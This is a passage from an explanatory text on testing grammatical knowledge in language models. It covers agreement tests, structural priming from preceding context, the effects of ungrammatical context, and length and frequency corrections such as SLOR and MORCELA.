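A convincing test of whether a model knows subject-verb agreement needs many nouns as well as many verbs, because a small set of nouns could be easy by chance. Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, tested hundreds of nouns in ten tasks, with 500 sets of sentences for each noun and task. Nouns that gave good results in one task tended to do so in others, and often in other models too.

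Some of the words should also be unlikely in that position. Using rare words is not enough, because Yu and colleagues found that a noun's frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in their scores. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) provides agreement tests with rare nouns, such as "The archivists that can be relied upon to handle fragile documents take". To test for the problem that Newman and colleagues found, the researcher also has to sort verbs by the probability the model gives them after the preamble, and report results for likely and unlikely verbs separately. If the model has a general rule, its score should stay high when the verb is a strange choice, as in "The keys to the cabinet swim".

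Nonce words should appear in a sentence that shows their number without giving away the answer. Yu and colleagues added "wug" as a singular noun and "wuz" as a plural one, and trained models on just five sentences with the new word. The models could learn a new noun's number from several kinds of examples. A model might be given "The wug is" followed by an adjective, and then have to choose between "himself" and "themselves" in another sentence. Choosing correctly is better evidence than repeating "is", because the model has to connect two effects of the noun's number.

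Finally, the test needs a control construction in which the rule does not apply. The correct form is "exists" after "The key to the cabinets" and "exist" after "The keys to the cabinet", but after "will" it is "exist" with both subjects. A model that has learned agreement should change the verb to match the subject only when "will" is absent. If it also prefers "exists" after "The key to the cabinets will", it has only learned to associate "key" with a verb ending in "-s". The researcher can also divide sentences of a single type into two arbitrary groups and repeat the analysis. If the analysis finds a difference between those groups too, it cannot support a claim about agreement.

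## How far does the preceding text decide the continuation?

A language model conditions on all the text before its continuation, and the preamble may be only the last few words of that text. If an earlier sentence contains the target construction, the model becomes more likely to produce that construction. People also tend to reuse the structure of a recent sentence. Psycholinguists call this tendency structural priming and the earlier sentence the prime.

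### Structural priming in people

*Structural Priming* (Pickering and Ferreira, 2008) traces the first systematic observation of the repetition to a 1980 study of burglars talking over walkie-talkies. Two years later, Levelt and Kelter asked Dutch shopkeepers when their shops closed. If the question began with the Dutch word for "at", the answer tended to be "at five o'clock"; otherwise it tended to be just "five o'clock". The shopkeepers may only have been repeating a word, so this is weak evidence about grammar.

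In 1986, Kathryn Bock tested whether speakers reuse sentence structures outside conversation. Her participants, who thought they were doing a memory test, repeated a sentence aloud and then described an unrelated picture. Some repeated a prepositional dative, "A rock climber sold some cocaine to an undercover agent", and others the double-object version, "A rock climber sold an undercover agent some cocaine". Speakers were more likely to say "the man is reading a story to the boy" after the prepositional dative, and "the man is reading the boy a story" after the double-object dative. Bock found the same effect with active and passive sentences.

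The prime and the description had different nouns and verbs, but both prepositional datives contained "to", so the repeated word could have caused the priming. Bock tested this explanation in 1989 with primes like "the secretary was taking a cake to her boss" and "the secretary was baking a cake for her boss". Prepositional descriptions of the pictures needed "to", yet the primes with "for" worked just as well. Later experiments found priming from one language to another, where the sentences share hardly any words. Speakers must therefore represent the structure separately from the words that fill it.

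Priming is stronger when the prime and the new sentence have the same verb, an effect psycholinguists call the lexical boost. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the boost fades quickly, but priming without a shared verb can last through ten intervening sentences. It also occurs in people with amnesia, whose memory for the prime is impaired.

If a model shows priming between sentences that share no words, it must represent something about their structure. But priming also confounds continuation tasks, because when earlier text contains the target construction, the share of continuations that use it reflects that text as well as the model's own preference.

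### Chat assistants that complete two preambles

In *The Representation of Verbs* (1998), Pickering and Branigan adapted Bock's experiment to written completions. People completed a preamble that steered them towards one kind of dative, then another that allowed both, such as "The patient showed". In the first position, "The racing driver gave the torn overall" leads to a prepositional dative, because an overall is something one gives to a person, and "The racing driver gave the helpful mechanic" leads to a double-object dative.

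Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, gave 32 such pairs to early-2023 versions of ChatGPT and to Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, and ran each item 1,000 times. ChatGPT completed the second preamble with a prepositional dative 71% of the time after writing one for the first, and 58% of the time after writing a double-object dative. For Vicuna, the figures were 81% and 51%. Both models also showed a lexical boost. Excluding the items that appear as examples in the original research papers did not change the pattern, so the models were probably not just reproducing a published result.

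These figures don't show which prime caused the difference. ChatGPT's rate without any prime could have been 58%, which would mean only the prepositional prime had an effect, or 71%, which would mean only the double-object prime did. Cai and colleagues also did not include Bock's comparison with "for", so the models may have been repeating the word "to" rather than the sentence structure.

### Four kinds of context

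Pucci and colleagues included the missing baselines. In September 2026 they reported results for seven base models from the Phi, Gemma, EuroLLM and Qwen families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model continued preambles such as "The student sent the", under four conditions:

- No context: the preamble stood alone.
- Non-dative prime: a sentence such as "Roger is lucky" came first.
- Unrelated dative prime: a dative sentence about other people and things came first.
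- Coherent dative prime: the subject of the preamble was a person from the prime, as when a sentence about giving a toy to a man preceded "The man sent the".

The researchers sampled one continuation per prompt and kept only its first sentence. This also prevented a dative in the first sentence from priming another one in the second. A classifier then labelled each sentence as a prepositional dative, a double-object dative or neither. These are the average percentages for the seven models:

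| Text before the preamble | Prepositional datives | Double-object datives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Non-dative prime | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Unrelated prime with the other dative | 19.9 | 4.3 |
| Unrelated prime with the same dative | 27.3 | 9.0 |
| Coherent prime with the same dative | 33.3 | 21.2 |

A prime without a dative made almost no difference. A prepositional prime tripled the rate of prepositional datives, but a double-object prime also more than doubled it, from 9.1% to 19.9%. A likely reason is that "The student sent a letter" is already a complete sentence, and a model that has just processed a sentence about giving is more likely to add who received the letter. About 11 points of the 18-point rise after a prepositional prime don't depend on which dative the prime contained. A researcher who compared primed continuations only with unprimed ones would attribute all 18 points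 to structural priming. The remaining 7 points are evidence of priming, and the difference between matching and mismatched primes was significant in every model for both datives.

We can also set aside the general rise in datives by looking only at continuations that contain one. By the averages in the table, 78% of these were prepositional with no context, 86% after an unrelated prepositional prime, and 69% after an unrelated double-object prime. Each prime therefore shifted the share by about nine points toward its own structure. The total difference of 18 points falls between ChatGPT's 13 and Vicuna's 30.

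Coherent primes had larger effects than unrelated ones, especially for double-object datives, which rose from 9.0% to 21.2%. The increase for prepositional datives was smaller and not significant for Gemma-2-9B. Some of this may again be a general rise in datives, since a story about a man who receives a toy can easily continue with him passing it on. Testing this would require a coherent prime with the other dative. The coherent items also repeat a noun, so they do not separate the effect of a connected story from that of a repeated word.

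Continuations that matched the structure of the prime also repeated more of its words. Pucci and colleagues measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. In a hand-labelled sample from three models, the overlap after unrelated primes was .07 to .08 when the structures differed and .11 to .12 when they matched. After coherent primes, it was .11 to .12 when the structures differed and .19 to .22 when they matched.

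Part of this increase follows from the grammar. Suppose the prime is "The princess gave a book to the man" and the model continues "The student sent a" with "letter to his teacher". The prime and the continuation contain ten different words and share only "to", so the overlap is .10. If the model had written "letter yesterday" instead, the overlap would be zero. The larger increase after coherent primes probably also involves content words, for example when a model continues a story about a book with another sentence about the book. The measurements don't show whether repeating the structure leads the model to repeat words or the other way around.

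### Absolute and relative gains

A matching prime raised the rate of prepositional datives by 7.4 percentage points and the rate of double-object datives by 4.7 points, compared with a mismatched prime. The relative increase was larger for double-object datives, at 110% compared with 37% for prepositional datives.

Such reversals are common when the base rates differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prime raises prepositional datives from 40% to 50% and double-object datives from 5% to 10%. The prepositional dative gains ten points and the double-object dative only five, but the first has grown by a quarter and the second has doubled. In log odds, the double-object dative also gains more:

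prepositional: log(0.50/0.50) − log(0.40/0.60) ≈ 0.41

double-object: log(0.10/0.90) − log(0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.75

The absolute gain is the right measure of how many continuations in a sample a prime has changed. A relative measure better shows how strongly a prime shifts the model's preference, but it becomes unstable when the base rate is close to zero. A paper that reports only one of them can make either construction look more susceptible to priming, depending on which one it reports.

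Pucci and colleagues tested whether the relative and absolute gains differed between the two kinds of dative. Against mismatched primes, double-object datives had a significantly larger relative gain (p = .002), while the larger absolute gain for prepositional datives was borderline (p = .06). Against the other two baselines, prepositional datives had a clearly larger absolute gain, and the relative gains did not differ significantly.

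### What the classifier missed

The classifier was a version of BERT that the researchers had trained on dative and non-dative sentences built largely from templates. Its accuracy was 100% on held-out sentences of the same kind, but between 86% and 90% on hand-labelled continuations from three of the models. The models wrote kinds of sentences that the templates did not cover, such as "The husband took the juice to the cinema in two parts", which has "to" but no recipient.

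Even the 86% figure overstates the classifier's performance, since most continuations contain no dative. The classifier found only 58% to 65% of the actual double-object datives (its recall), and 83% to 94% of its "double-object" labels were correct (its precision). For prepositional datives, recall was 54% to 75% and precision was 50% to 72%, so for one of the models, half of the sentences labeled as prepositional datives were something else.

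These figures allow a rough correction. Precision times the measured rate gives the rate of correctly labelled datives, and so does recall times the true rate. Therefore:

true rate ≈ measured rate × precision / recall

For double-object datives, this makes the true rates about 1.4 to 1.5 times the measured ones. For prepositional datives, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, and the true rates are about 0.9 to 1.0 times the measured ones. If we apply the average corrections to all seven models, the gain from a matching prime over a mismatched one is about 7 points for both datives. Classifier error could therefore explain the borderline difference in absolute gains. The difference from the no-context baseline is too large for these corrections to remove.

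Correcting both rates by the same factor leaves the relative gain unchanged, but classifier errors may not affect both rates in the same proportion. If the classifier wrongly finds a double-object dative in 1% of all continuations, those errors make up a larger share of a 2.6% base rate than of a 9% primed rate, so the relative gain would look smaller than it is. Checking each condition by hand, as recommended earlier for parsers, would catch this.

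The researchers labelled 2,700 continuations by hand, 100 for each combination of model, prime structure and context. All three models produced more prepositional datives after unrelated prepositional primes than with no context, but the increase was significant only in Phi-2, from 6% to 22%. Unrelated double-object primes raised double-object datives by only one or two percentage points, and none of these increases was significant. Double-object datives are so rare that, with samples of 100, a real rise from 3% to 9% would fail to reach significance about half the time. Coherent double-object primes had a clearer effect, with rates of 18% to 21%, compared with 4% to 9% after unrelated ones. The hand labels therefore support priming in general, but the evidence that unrelated primes affect double-object datives comes from the classifier.

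### Rarer structures prime more strongly

In people, an unexpected prime has a larger effect than an expected one. Psycholinguists call this the inverse frequency effect, and the larger relative gain for double-object datives fits it, since the models rarely produce them. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, had already found it by scoring sentences written in advance. Their measure compares the probability of a sentence T with structure X after two primes P, one with the same structure and one with the alternative structure Y:

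priming effect(X) = log P(Tˣ | Pˣ) − log P(Tˣ | Pʸ)

This is a relative measure, because a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.2.

They tested eight models, from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, on datives from a collection that Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) had built for this purpose. In the strictest condition, where the prime and the scored sentence shared no words, not even "the" or "to", only 26% to 38% of the items showed a positive priming effect for both datives, and most models favoured the double-object dative. People usually show priming for both, with a stronger effect for the prepositional dative.

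The measure itself exaggerates the imbalance. "The baker gave the cake to the lady" and "The baker gave the lady the cake" begin with the same four words. If a prepositional prime makes "The baker gave the" more probable than a double-object prime does, the score for the prepositional dative rises and the other score falls by the same amount, for reasons unrelated to matching structures. Jumelet and colleagues therefore also measured the effect from the first word that differs, and the negative correlation between the two scores weakened, from −.76 to −.52 for Llama 2's chat version.

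More surprising primes had larger priming effects for both datives. Double-object priming was also stronger with verbs that a model preferred in the prepositional dative. These and the other factors together explained only about a quarter of the variation in the size of the effect.

One explanation of the inverse frequency effect in people is that they learn from errors. A listener who predicts one structure and hears another adjusts future predictions, and the adjustment grows with the error. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, use the effect to test whether in-context learning in language models works in a similar way. The effect alone cannot settle the question, because human text already contains the pattern and, as Jumelet and colleagues point out, models may have learned it from there. Whatever the cause, a single stray example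 in a continuation task is especially likely to distort the results for a rare construction.

Shared function words were among the strongest predictors of priming in the models, whereas Bock found that people could be primed without a shared preposition. This makes the prepositional results from ChatGPT and Vicuna harder to interpret. The problem also affects the unrelated primes in the experiment by Pucci and colleagues. Those primes shared no words with the preamble, but a model could still repeat "to" from the prime in its continuation. The double-object dative has no preposition to repeat, so its increase is better evidence of an abstract structure, although a model could still be repeating a sequence of articles and nouns.

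### Overlap in conversation

A chat assistant's context usually includes sentences that the user wrote, so the grammar of its replies may come partly from the user. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, measured this in 16 Llama and Gemma models (eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions). The data came from 707 short English dialogues between people, in which earlier researchers had replaced one speaker's later turns with text from a model. Each of a model's 1,901 replies could be compared with what a person had said at the same point.

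A parser broke every turn down into grammatical rules, such as "a verb phrase consists of a verb and a noun phrase". Eberstadt checked which rules from the partner's turn reappeared in the reply. Instruction-tuned models reused 19% to 26% of them and base models 14% to 17%. Every instruction-tuned model reused more than the people did, while the base models were close to the human level or slightly above it.

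This may not show that instruction tuning makes a model copy its partner's grammar, because a reply with more structure will contain more of the partner's rules by chance. A reply of three clauses will almost certainly include a noun phrase with an article, for example, while "Yes, sure" can hardly repeat anything. Eberstadt dealt with this in two ways, first by comparing each reply with a turn from an unrelated conversation. All 16 models overlapped more with their actual partner than with the unrelated turn, but the difference was smaller for the instruction-tuned models, which also overlapped more with unrelated turns than the other models did.

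The second was to hold constant the number of different rules in the reply. The odds that an instruction-tuned model would reuse a given rule were then about 40% lower than for a base model. All eight base models exceeded people, with odds about 2 to 2.5 times as high. Five of the instruction-tuned models were modestly above people, and three did not differ detectably from them. The high overall overlap of instruction-tuned models therefore comes largely from the number of different rules they use in a reply.

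Even the adjusted figures don't isolate priming. A reply and the turn before it share a topic, and some phrases and constructions are common to that topic. The extra overlap with the actual partner was larger for rarer rules, as the inverse frequency effect would predict, but rare rules may also be more closely tied to particular topics. The model also determines how many rules its reply contains, so holding that number constant describes the replies without showing what caused them. The models could also write at most 40 tokens, a limit the people did not have.

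Differences in length can also distort comparisons of how often chat assistants and people use a construction. An assistant that writes three sentences has more chances to use a double-object dative than a person who writes five words. Counting datives per verb that allows them, or taking only the first clause from each response, makes the comparison fairer.

### Ungrammatical context

Preceding text can also change which sentence of a minimal pair a model prefers. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) added up to 1,000 tokens of other sentences before minimal pairs from BLiMP and SyntaxGym. They tested GPT-2 and five OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and subtracted each model's accuracy without the added context from its accuracy with it.

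Putting grammatical sentences of the same type before the test pair raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Ungrammatical sentences with the same kind of error lowered it, by more than 70 points for the largest model when the context was long. A model that falls 70 points from 80% accuracy chooses the ungrammatical sentence nine times out of ten. Ungrammatical sentences of other types lowered accuracy by at most about 20 points, and grammatical ones of other types raised it only slightly. Wikipedia passages had no significant effect at any length.

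The large drop in scores after ungrammatical context is better evidence that the model had picked up the error as the pattern to follow than that it had not learned the rule. A model that could not distinguish the correct sentences from the incorrect ones would not reverse its preference so consistently. A researcher who saw only the scores after ungrammatical context, however, would conclude that the model had not learned the rule. Shared words and similar grammatical relations explained little of the change, with correlations of .18 and .11 across sentence types, but these measures are coarse and could miss a more specific cue, such as a particular verb ending after a particular kind of noun.

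The models are old, but ungrammatical context affected the larger OPT models more than the smaller ones, so there is no reason to assume that scale removes the problem. The problem can arise by accident if a program scores a long list of minimal pairs without clearing the context, because each pair then follows correct and incorrect examples of the same rule.

### Keeping the context under control

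The simplest precaution is to start each item in a fresh context. For a base model, the prompt should contain only the preamble and any prime. For a chat assistant, each item needs a new conversation, without stored memories of earlier ones. Putting unrelated sentences between items is a weaker precaution, because priming lasts a long time in people.

The instruction is also part of the context. "Give me a continuation of this sentence" is a double-object dative, whereas "Continue this sentence" contains no dative. An experimenter studying datives in a chat assistant should use the second wording, or compare several. Worked examples in the prompt also act as primes, so they should contain both constructions equally often. Their order should vary from run to run, because Sinclair and colleagues found that priming in models builds up over several sentences and is stronger when the primes are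 recent.

Sometimes the items have to share a context, for instance to reproduce a session in which people completed many preambles in a row. The researcher should then shuffle the items for every run and report how the results change with position. The first item in each session has no earlier items to prime it, so it provides a baseline without extra work.

In a priming experiment, the most important control is a prime with the alternative structure, since the general rise in datives would have looked like priming in a comparison with no context. Neutral primes also need checking. Pucci and colleagues went through about 300 short stories by hand to make sure the sentences they took contained no datives. To rule out repetition of "to", researchers can follow Bock and use primes with "for" before preambles whose verbs take "to", such as "The student sent the". Multilingual models allow a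 stricter test, in which the prime and the target sentence are in different languages. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found priming in this setting, where repeating the prime's words is a much less likely explanation.

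## How do length, word frequency and plausibility distort the score of a continuation?

Even in a fresh context, the probability of a continuation depends on more than its grammar. Length has the most mechanical effect, because each added token multiplies the probability by a number below one. In the earlier example, "are missing" had a probability of 0.006 after "The keys to the cabinet", so "are missing again" must have a lower probability, though it is just as grammatical.

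Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, discuss two continuations of "The key to the cabinets". One is "are on the table", which is ungrammatical but a common kind of slip. The other is "was so thoroughly rusted that it was impossible to fit into the keyhole", which is grammatical but has 13 words instead of four. GPT-2's probabilities for the two sentences differ by a factor of 146 trillion, or about 47 bits. (The paper names the long sentence as the more probable one, but this appears to be a slip, because the example illustrates the opposite.)

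Rare words also lower the score. "The keys to the cabinet are on the credenza" is less probable than the same sentence with "table", mainly because "credenza" is rare. Unlikely situations lower the score even when all the words are common, as in "The keys to the cabinet are in the soup".

### Messages and errors

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, offer a simple theory of how these influences combine with grammar. They treat the probability of a string as the result of two things, the message that somebody wanted to express and whether they expressed it without a grammatical error:

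P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over every message m and both values of g

Here g is 1 if the message is expressed correctly and 0 if it is expressed with an error. For each possible message and each value of g, we multiply the probability of the message, the probability of expressing it correctly or with an error, as g specifies, and the probability that exactly this string results. We then add up the products.

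The theory assumes that each message has exactly one correct string. To make this work, Hu and colleagues count the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express two different messages. They also assume that errors are rare, that their probability ε is about the same for every message, and that a faulty string usually resembles the correct one. From these assumptions they derive two approximations:

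log P(correct string) ≈ log P(m)

log P(string with one error) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

The theory treats A as constant, although it depends on how many different errors are possible and on which other messages have similar strings. Length and word frequency enter through P(m), since a long and detailed message, or one about an unusual object, is improbable. If two strings express the same message, subtracting one line from the other removes P(m) and leaves only the effect of the error, which is the formal argument for using minimal pairs.

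The argument fails when the messages differ. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings that combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the eight are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People mention one moon far more often than several, and here that difference outweighs the grammatical error. Similarly, a model could reasonably give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because sentences about "he" are much more common than sentences about Cordelia.

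Hu and colleagues include "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" among the minimal pairs in their example, but the second sentence is more likely to be a faulty version of "The moon emerges", so the pair is poorly matched in meaning. Continuation tasks can largely avoid this problem by keeping the preamble fixed, since both "emerges" and "emerge" complete a statement about one moon when they follow "The moon". The two verb forms may still differ in frequency, so the experimenter should also test them after "The moons".

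### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs from existing collections. They used the base models GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and Chinese versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B for Chinese.

The theory predicts that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together, because the sentences share a message. If probability reflected only grammar, all ungrammatical sentences would have a probability near zero. Hu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the two log probabilities. They also estimated the difference in meaning within each pair from the distance between the sentences' embeddings, and the correlation generally weakened as this distance grew. These results fit the theory, but they don't separate the effect of shared meaning from that of shared wording. Two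 sentences that differ in one word share most of their words, which alone would make their probabilities similar.

The second prediction is that the difference in log probability within a pair should track the difference in human acceptability judgments. The English pairs came from articles in *Linguistic Inquiry* and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook, and people had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. Some pairs had little wording in common. One matched a sentence about apples that "fell just a short fall" with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore dropped the quarter of the pairs whose wording differed most. In the remaining pairs, larger differences in log probability went with larger differences in ratings, in both languages. For English, the relationship weakened when the sentences were further apart in meaning, as predicted.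 It did not clearly weaken for Chinese, but there were only 213 Chinese pairs before the filtering, and their distances in meaning varied less.

The third prediction concerns unpaired sentences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common message has a surprisal of 30 bits when written correctly, a rare one has 45, and an error adds 10 to either. The faulty versions then have surprisals of 40 and 55 bits. Each correct sentence is more probable than its own faulty version, but the faulty version of the common message, at 40 bits, is more probable than the correct version of the rare one, at 45.

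Hu and colleagues measured this overlap with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The four invented sentences have an AUC of 0.75, because the grammatical sentence scores higher in three of the four combinations, although a test with matched pairs would give 100%.

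Hu and colleagues tried five scores on five English collections, and neither model's AUC was higher than .75 with any of them. On matched pairs, the models were right about 80% of the time. These figures are directly comparable because an AUC is the accuracy on randomly matched pairs. The gap looks modest only for the best AUC, .75, which Hu and colleagues reached only with scores that correct for length. Some researchers take the overlap as evidence that models do not represent grammaticality, but the invented example shows that it can occur even if a model gets every matched pair right.

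Hu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models nearly always write grammatical sentences, yet often give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one. The theory suggests this happens because how often a model writes grammatical sentences depends on the total probability of all grammatical strings, about 1 − ε, while the AUC compares individual strings. Most grammatical sentences are individually very improbable, but there are so many that together they take up nearly all of the probability. The share of errors in a sample and the score of a single string can therefore give very different impressions of the same model.

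### Correcting for length and frequency

The simplest correction for length is the mean log probability, which divides the log probability of a string by its number of tokens N:

mean log probability = (1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Pauls and Klein introduced in 2012, also corrects for word frequency:

SLOR = (1/N) × Σ [log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) − log P(wᵢ)]

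P(wᵢ) is the token's unigram probability, its share of the tokens in a large body of text. SLOR measures how much more probable a string's tokens are, on average, in their context than in general. A rare word that fits its context well can therefore raise the score.

Four continuations of "The key to the cabinets" illustrate how the measures differ: "was here", "are here", "was badly corroded" and "are badly corroded". The log probabilities are invented and given in bits. After the preamble, "was" has −2 and "are" has −5. After either verb, "here" has −7 and "badly" has −10, and "corroded" has −9 after "badly". The unigram log probabilities are −7 for both "was" and "are", −10 for "here", −14 for "badly" and −21 for "corroded".

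| Continuation | Grammatical? | Log probability | Mean log probability | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was here | yes | −9 | −4.5 | 4 |
| are here | no | −12 | −6 | 2.5 |
| was badly corroded | yes | −21 | −7 | 7 |
| are badly corroded | no | −24 | −8 | 6 |

Raw log probability ranks the ungrammatical "are here" far above the grammatical "was badly corroded". Mean log probability narrows the gap but keeps the order, because "badly" and "corroded" are still rare. SLOR reverses the order, giving "was badly corroded" 7 and "are here" 2.5. But SLOR also ranks the ungrammatical "are badly corroded" above the grammatical "was here", 6 to 4, because "corroded" is much more probable here than in general. All the measures rank the grammatical continuation higher only when the same words follow "was" and "are".

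Researchers also need to specify whether N counts only the continuation or the whole sentence. The preamble adds the same amount to the raw log probability of every continuation, so it doesn't affect that ranking, but it can change a ranking by mean log probability. If the five words of the preamble had a total log probability of −60, the average over the whole sentence would be about −10.3 for "are here" and −10.1 for "was badly corroded", which reverses their order from averaging over the continuation alone.

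Averages can also mislead when one construction is longer than another. "Gave the book to the man" has one more word than "gave the man the book". The extra word lowers the raw log probability, but if "to" is easy to predict after "gave the book", it raises the mean. Neither score is a neutral measure of which dative the model prefers. It is safer, as with the comparative correlative, to score the same two continuations after two different preambles or primes and see how the difference between their scores changes.

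### Fitting the corrections to each model

SLOR applies the same correction to every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, questioned this and proposed a measure called MORCELA, which estimates the size of the corrections from human ratings:

MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

Here p is the log probability of the sentence, u is the sum of its unigram log probabilities, and ℓ is its length in tokens. β controls the correction for frequency, and γ adjusts the correction for length, because adding γ/ℓ raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the formula equals SLOR.

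They fitted β and γ separately for models from the Pythia and OPT families, using ratings of 1,450 English sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*. They repeatedly fitted the formula on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. MORCELA matched people's ratings better than SLOR for every model. For the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models, its correlation with the ratings was up to .17 higher than SLOR's and up to .33 higher than that of raw log probability. The ratings of two randomly chosen halves of the human raters correlated at .86, and MORCELA closed 46% of the gap between SLOR and that ceiling.

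The best value of β was below 1 for every model, and the best value of γ was above 0, so SLOR corrects too much for both frequency and length. Most of the improvement came from γ. Changing β alone made little difference, but it helped when combined with γ, especially in larger models.

Larger models needed a smaller correction for frequency (β), which Tjuatja and colleagues attribute to the models' better use of context. The name of a chemical compound is rare in general but may be quite predictable in a chemistry article, and a model that can predict it there penalizes it less. On about 100 million tokens of text, they found that the Pythia models that predicted rare tokens better also tended to need a smaller β. Applying SLOR to a small and a large model therefore overcorrects the large one more, which can distort the comparison.

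In the invented example, β = 0.7 and γ = 10 would give the two grammatical continuations scores of 6.5 and 6.1 and the two ungrammatical ones 5.1 and 5.0, so all four would be in the right order. Real values have to come from ratings, and values based on 1,450 sentences of one kind in one language may not suit other material. If a researcher fits the correction to human ratings, a good match with those same ratings is no longer independent evidence that the model resembles people.

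SLOR and MORCELA require unigram probabilities, which are easy to calculate only if the training data is public, as it is for Pythia. For OPT, Tjuatja and colleagues estimated these probabilities from text that the largest model in their study had generated. Hu and colleagues used a large sample of web text instead.

Well-matched pairs make most of these corrections unnecessary. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual collection of minimal pairs about words such as "any" and "ever", checks this for words missing from a model's vocabulary. The sentences in a pair differ only in their negation, so both normally contain the same unknown words, and these cannot explain why one sentence scores higher. Researchers should also check that both continuations have the same number of tokens, since one word can contain more tokens than another.

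### Length in free continuations

When a model writes freely, length affects the counts rather than a score, and dividing by the number of tokens doesn't solve the problem.

A token limit can cut a sentence off before the target construction appears. Suppose a model continues "The student sent the" with "letter that she had written during the long train journey home to her mother". With a limit of ten tokens, the text stops before "to", and a classifier finds no prepositional dative. The double-object dative is cut off less often, because the recipient normally comes directly after the verb. A tight limit can therefore change the proportion of the two datives. It also produces fragments that look like grammatical errors.

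Letting the model continue until the sentence ends solves this problem, provided the limit is high enough that few continuations reach it. Those that do should be counted as a separate category and reported with the results. Repeating the count with a higher limit shows whether the limit affects the results. Aina and Linzen used a fixed limit and had to discard only 0.2% of the continuations for the NP/S ambiguity as unclassifiable, and 0.6% (GPT-2) and 1.4% (LSTM) for the NP/Z ambiguity, so truncation can't have made many of their sentences unusable.

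Longer texts are more likely to contain a given construction, and the difference can be large. If each sentence independently has a probability q of containing a double-object dative, the probability of finding at least one in n sentences is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.04, this is 4% for one sentence and about 18% for five. A chat assistant that writes five sentences would seem to favour the construction more than four times as much as a person who writes one, even if both use it at the same rate. Keeping only the first sentence, as Pucci and colleagues did, or counting uses per suitable verb avoids this problem.

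Longer continuations are also more likely to contain errors. With the 1.5% risk per token assumed earlier, about 14% of 10-token continuations would contain at least one error, compared with 36% of 30-token ones. A researcher can compare models more fairly by dividing the number of errors by the number of tokens.

That rate can still mislead if one error leads to others. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, longer ungrammatical contexts lowered accuracy more. They took those contexts from existing test collections, so the experiment did not test whether a model's own errors have this effect, but they might. To avoid this problem, researchers can stop counting at the first error in each continuation. The error rate is then the number of continuations that contain an error, divided by the total number of tokens up to the first error in each continuation, or up to its end if it has none.

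Longer sentences often put more words between two words that depend on each other, such as a subject and its verb. After "The keys", one model may write "are on the table", while another writes "to the old cabinet in the hall are on the table". The second has set itself a harder agreement problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of model A's sentences have a short gap and 10% have a long one, while model B writes equal numbers of both:

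| | Correct with a short gap | Correct with a long gap | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 70% | 91.6% |
| Model B | 96% | 76% | 86% |

Model B is better with both kinds of gap, but its overall score is lower because it writes harder sentences. To correct for this, the researcher can record the distance between the two words, and any nouns in between that could attract the verb, and compare the models at equal distances. The researcher can also put the intervening words in the preamble, so that the gap is the same for every model. *BLiMPPI* reports the average distance between words like "any" and the negation they depend on for each of its languages, which helps readers judge whether a difference between languages might be due to distance.

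### A signal of grammaticality inside the model

If probability mixes grammar with so much else, a model might still represent grammaticality separately. Jane Li and Najoung Kim tested this in July 2026 in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, using 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Li and Kim took the list of numbers that represents the last token of each sentence inside the model, averaged these lists separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and calculated the difference between the two averages:

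θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

This difference defines a direction, θ, in representation space. A new sentence counts as grammatical if θ · x is greater than 0, where x is the sentence's centred representation. The probe is very simple, so it has little room to learn a complicated rule of its own.

The direction was calculated from sentences in linguistics articles and a textbook, then tested on the 67 sets of sentences in BLiMP. A probe succeeded on a set if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of a probe with shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13% of the sets for the smallest Pythia model to 94% for the largest Qwen3 model. In a second experiment, the signal appeared at the first word that made a sentence ungrammatical, but not at the word before it. This matters for continuation tasks because the model's internal state reflects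 an error before the sentence is finished.

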